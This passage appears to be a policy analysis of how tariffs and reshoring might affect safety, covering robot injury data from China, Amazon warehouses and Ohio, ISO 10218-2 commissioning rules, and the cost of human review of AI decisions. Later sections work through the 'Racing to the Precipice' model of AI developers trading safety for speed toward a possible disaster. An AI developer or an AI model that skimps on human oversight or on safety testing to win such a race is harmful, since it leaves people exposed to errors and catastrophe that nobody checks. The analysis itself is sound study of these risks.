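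The most favourable estimate, from research presented in VoxDev's *How robots have improved worker safety in China* (2025), is that robots reduced serious workplace accidents in Chinese cities by 68.5% between 2013 and 2019. This is hard to believe because accidents fell by 82% in total, which would leave very little of the decline to be explained by better enforcement of safety rules.

### Faster work in warehouses

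Amazon's warehouses show the opposite pattern to American factories. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found 40% fewer severe injuries in warehouses with robots but 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries were those that made people miss work, such as broken bones. Non-severe injuries were mostly sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems. On these figures, robots increase the total number of injuries unless severe ones were nearly twice as common as non-severe ones to begin with.

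The pace of work explains at least part of the increase. Robots took over the heavy lifting and long walks, but some workers said they had to pick two to three times as many items as people in traditional warehouses, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). Milder injuries rose especially sharply around Prime Day and the winter holidays, when orders peak. This is the best evidence for premise 7, because the harm came from working too fast. But a warehouse could set the same daily targets even if it installed its robots slowly.

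Amazon and its critics have published injury figures that seem to conflict. The labour blog OnLabor reports a union coalition's finding that robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, 54% more than other sites. Amazon says its robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable injuries and 18% fewer injuries that led to time off in 2022, according to Retail Brew (2023). Different definitions may explain some of the gap. Reveal's *What are injury rates like at Amazon warehouses?* (2020) counted injuries that led to job restrictions as serious, whereas Burtch and his co-authors called them non-severe. The figures also cover different years, and neither comparison adjusts for other differences between the sites.

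### Collaborative robots and the new standard

North American companies ordered 1,831 collaborative robots in the third quarter of 2026, up 56% from 1,174 a year earlier, based on figures from O'Shei and Plastics Machinery & Manufacturing. Orders for all other robots rose 20%. Collaborative robots often work without a cage, so more workers will depend on the robot stopping in time or touching them gently.

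Past injuries are weak evidence of how dangerous these robots are. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) classified 76% of 1,076 injury claims as involving people working together with a robot. The classification relied on descriptions of one to three sentences, and many of the accidents happened before companies commonly sold robots as collaborative. Claims fell by 51% over the period even as robots spread, which makes it hard to argue that more robots must mean more accidents. However, Ohio also lost many factory jobs in those years, and the pandemic disrupted 2020.

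The main international standard for robot installations, ISO 10218-2, avoids the term "collaborative robot". Under ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), only a whole application can count as collaborative, which includes the robot, its gripper or tool, the program, the parts it handles and the machinery around it. A robot arm that may be harmless when moving boxes of paper tissues is dangerous when carrying hot metal bolts.

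Before a line starts, the standard requires the company that builds it to assess the risks, including contact between people and moving parts. The builder must then reduce those risks through design, guards and stop functions. It must also commission the line and verify and validate the result, which includes checking the guards, the safety function settings and, where the robot may touch someone, the limits on how hard it may press or strike. The 2025 edition also covers cybersecurity and has grown from 72 pages to 223, according to Rocking Robots.

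The United States adopted the standard on 21 August 2025. According to The Robot Report, a separate part, approved that October, adds requirements for firms that use the robots. Such standards are voluntary, but a court or regulator can use them to judge whether an employer took reasonable care.

### What a rushed start would save

The standard applies to the whole application, so a firm that moves a robot line from Vietnam to Ohio can't simply rely on the checks it did in Vietnam, because the building, the people and perhaps the program will be different. A tariff gives the firm a reason to hurry through the new checks, because until the line starts, the firm pays duty on everything it imports.

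In the worked example, once the firm has paid for the machine, materials and labour at home cost $28 a unit, the same as buying the product abroad. Each week of delay therefore costs the firm the duty on a week's imports. At a 60% tariff and 10,000 units a year, that is about $3,200, so skipping four weeks of checks would save about $12,900.

In Ohio, the average robot-related claim that kept someone off work for eight days or more cost $47,526. Skipping the checks would therefore lose money if it caused one extra such claim for every three lines. But the insurer pays the claim, at least at first, and the worker bears losses that no claim covers. The incentive to skip the checks also grows with volume. At 100,000 units a year, the same four weeks would save $129,000. No study has examined whether firms moving production act on this incentive.

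A rushed plant might also rely on workers who are new to robots. Agency workers in factories made 98 of the Ohio claims, and Suresh and colleagues note that temporary workers often lack training and familiarity with the workplace. They also cite research in which injuries rose in the first years after industries in developing countries introduced robots, then fell as safety regulation took effect. If American factories have a similar learning period, a wave of reshoring would put many of them through it at once, while engineers who could help are in short supply.

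Some tariff deadlines don't put pressure on safety. The metal duty on imported robots rises at the start of 2028, but the rate depends on when the robot enters the country, not when the production line starts. A firm can import the robot in December 2027 and take until summer 2028 to test it.

### Imports and injuries

Trade protection might make work safer by reducing the competition firms face. *The effects of import competition on worker health* (McManus and Schaur, 2016) found that injury rates rose in American industries that competed with Chinese imports as those imports grew between 1996 and 2007. Deng, Mao and colleagues (2023) also found that Chinese competition worsened safety, because firms had less to spend on it and workers who feared for their jobs followed safety rules less closely. Lo Turco found that accidents in Italy increased as imports from China grew, apparently because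 workloads increased.

But *Import Competition and Workplace Safety in the U.S. Manufacturing Sector* (Lai, Lu and Ng, 2022) found the opposite. Injury rates were lower in industries that faced more imports, and these industries had a larger share of safe jobs and a smaller share of dangerous ones. Both results could be true if surviving plants become more dangerous while the most dangerous work moves abroad.

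By analogy, a tariff could give existing manufacturers more money for machine guards and training, but it could also bring back dangerous jobs. Neither effect is certain, since many effects of the China shock don't reverse when imports fall. A tariff on steel or parts would reduce the profits of firms that buy them, much as foreign competition did, and could lead to the same cuts to safety spending.

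### Checking the AI's work

A firm that uses AI for claims or accounts can reduce the harm from mistakes by testing the system first, training staff, and having someone who can spot and stop bad decisions. Research is lacking on whether tariffs, or deadlines of any kind, lead firms to skimp on these safeguards. There are reasons to expect cost pressure to have that effect, though, and the person who checks the decisions is the easiest safeguard to cut.

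*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that effective human oversight becomes prohibitively expensive to encourage as AI gets more reliable. Suppose, for example, that a careful check takes $1 worth of a reviewer's effort, and the firm pays a bonus for each mistake found. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus has to exceed $100 if one answer in 100 is wrong, and $10,000 if one in 10,000 is wrong. The firm could plant mistakes to keep reviewers alert, as airports do with fake images of weapons, but that also takes money and staff.

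Checking also becomes a larger share of the total cost as AI gets cheaper. In the earlier claims example, the AI cost $11 for each hour of work it replaced, and the contractor's checking cost $2.40, or 18% of the total. If the AI's price fell 13-fold in a year, checking would make up 74%. A manager told to cut costs because of a tariff would try to cut checking first. The proposed tax on outsourcing would strengthen that incentive by raising the cost of the contractor's checking to $3.

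The time pressure from tariffs is much weaker. If a 10% rise in labour costs brings a firm's switch to AI forward by two weeks, the firm can run the same tests two weeks earlier. It would start with a slightly older model, which would make only about 3% more mistakes if error rates halve each year. Where integration costs dominate and adoption comes forward by 1.8 years, the first model would make three and a half times as many mistakes as the one the firm would otherwise have started with. The firm can replace the model later if someone is still responsible for noticing its mistakes.

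Texas manufacturers don't seem to be in a rush, since many of those that have adopted AI are still only testing it.

### The race model

People who worry about competition among AI developers argue that trade protection might make developers hurry. Reshored factories would buy more AI, so developers could earn more by releasing the best model first. Trade conflict would also encourage governments to treat AI as a contest between nations. The US government's October 2026 finding that robot imports threaten national security might be a sign of this.

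*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known formal model of such a contest. In it, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so taking care slows a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

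A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who wins.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and one has a lead of *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It gains from doing so if

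*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* > *d* ÷ *e*.

The leader therefore chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't tempt the follower to cut corners:

safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead raises safety to 0.4. These numbers are not forecasts, but under the formula a race is most dangerous when the rivals are close and their enmity is high.

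More teams can also raise the risk, since the top two are then likely to be closer together. Risk falls if winning depends more on skill than on risk-taking. Surprisingly, teams take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

| In the model | Effect on danger | How trade policy might change it |
|---|---|---|
| More enmity | Rises | Tariffs and retaliation could make each country mind losing more |
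| A larger lead | Falls | Dearer data centres could narrow an American lead slightly |
| More teams | Can rise | A government could shelter a national developer that would otherwise fail |
| More information about rivals | Rises | Trade conflict could reduce contact between developers |
| Skill matters more than risk-taking | Falls | No obvious effect |

The entries in the third column are inferences. Enmity is the variable a trade conflict could most plausibly change by a large amount. The duties on data-centre equipment are probably too small to change who leads.

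The model can include factory demand as a bonus *r* that only the winner receives. With the bonus, enmity of *e* has the same effect as enmity of (*e* + *r*) ÷ (1 + *r*) without it. Suppose factories provide 10% of the revenue a winning developer could expect, and tariffs lead them to spend 10% more. The bonus is then 1%, which raises effective enmity from 0.5 to 0.505 and lowers safety from 0.2 to 0.198. The actual drop may be even smaller, because tariffs have had no visible effect on AI use among Texas manufacturers.

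### Reasons haste may do less harm

Developers sell one model after another, so they aren't competing for the single prize that the race model assumes. A customer who loses money because of a faulty model can leave or sue. Liability gives developers and the firms that use their models a reason to keep testing even when they are in a hurry. It works best when someone can trace the harm and the company can afford to pay for it, as with a crushed hand or a wrongly refused claim. It does little to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, such as the disaster in the race model, which ruins everyone.

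Protection may also reduce the pressure to automate. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, firms automate too much because each one keeps all the wages it saves but shares the loss of its workers' spending with every other firm in the market. The excess is proportional to 1 − 1 ÷ *N*, where *N* is the number of competing firms. If a tariff cut that number from ten to five, the excess would shrink by a ninth. The harm in the model is lost sales, not accidents, so the result applies to the pressure to automate and not to safety itself.

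If a permanent tariff slows automation, as Auray and colleagues predict, regulators and safety engineers would have more time to assess the risks. The delay would improve safety only if they used that time, because a factory that puts off buying a robot for two years doesn't get better at assessing the robot's risks just by waiting.

### Trade conflict and shared safety rules

Tariffs might harm safety more through their effects on diplomacy than through their effects on factories. In the race model, rivals would all be safer if they agreed to take more care, but each has to trust the others to keep the agreement. A trade conflict could make that harder, because governments might hold back safety talks as a bargaining chip, refuse the inspections an agreement needs, or suspect that a safety rule is a disguised trade barrier. This effect is plausible, but no study seems to have tested whether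 tariffs influence AI rules in this way.

Some cooperation has survived. In November 2024, with most of the 2018 tariffs still in force, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States adopted the international robot standard two weeks after the "reciprocal" tariffs of August 2025 took effect. But engineers had been working on that standard for years, and unlike an agreement to slow down the development of advanced AI, it doesn't require any country to give up an advantage over its rivals.

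In the talks that the White House ordered on robot imports, negotiators could respond to the proclamation's warning about insecure foreign parts by agreeing on a common security test that any supplier can take. The United States could instead use the warning to justify keeping the parts out.
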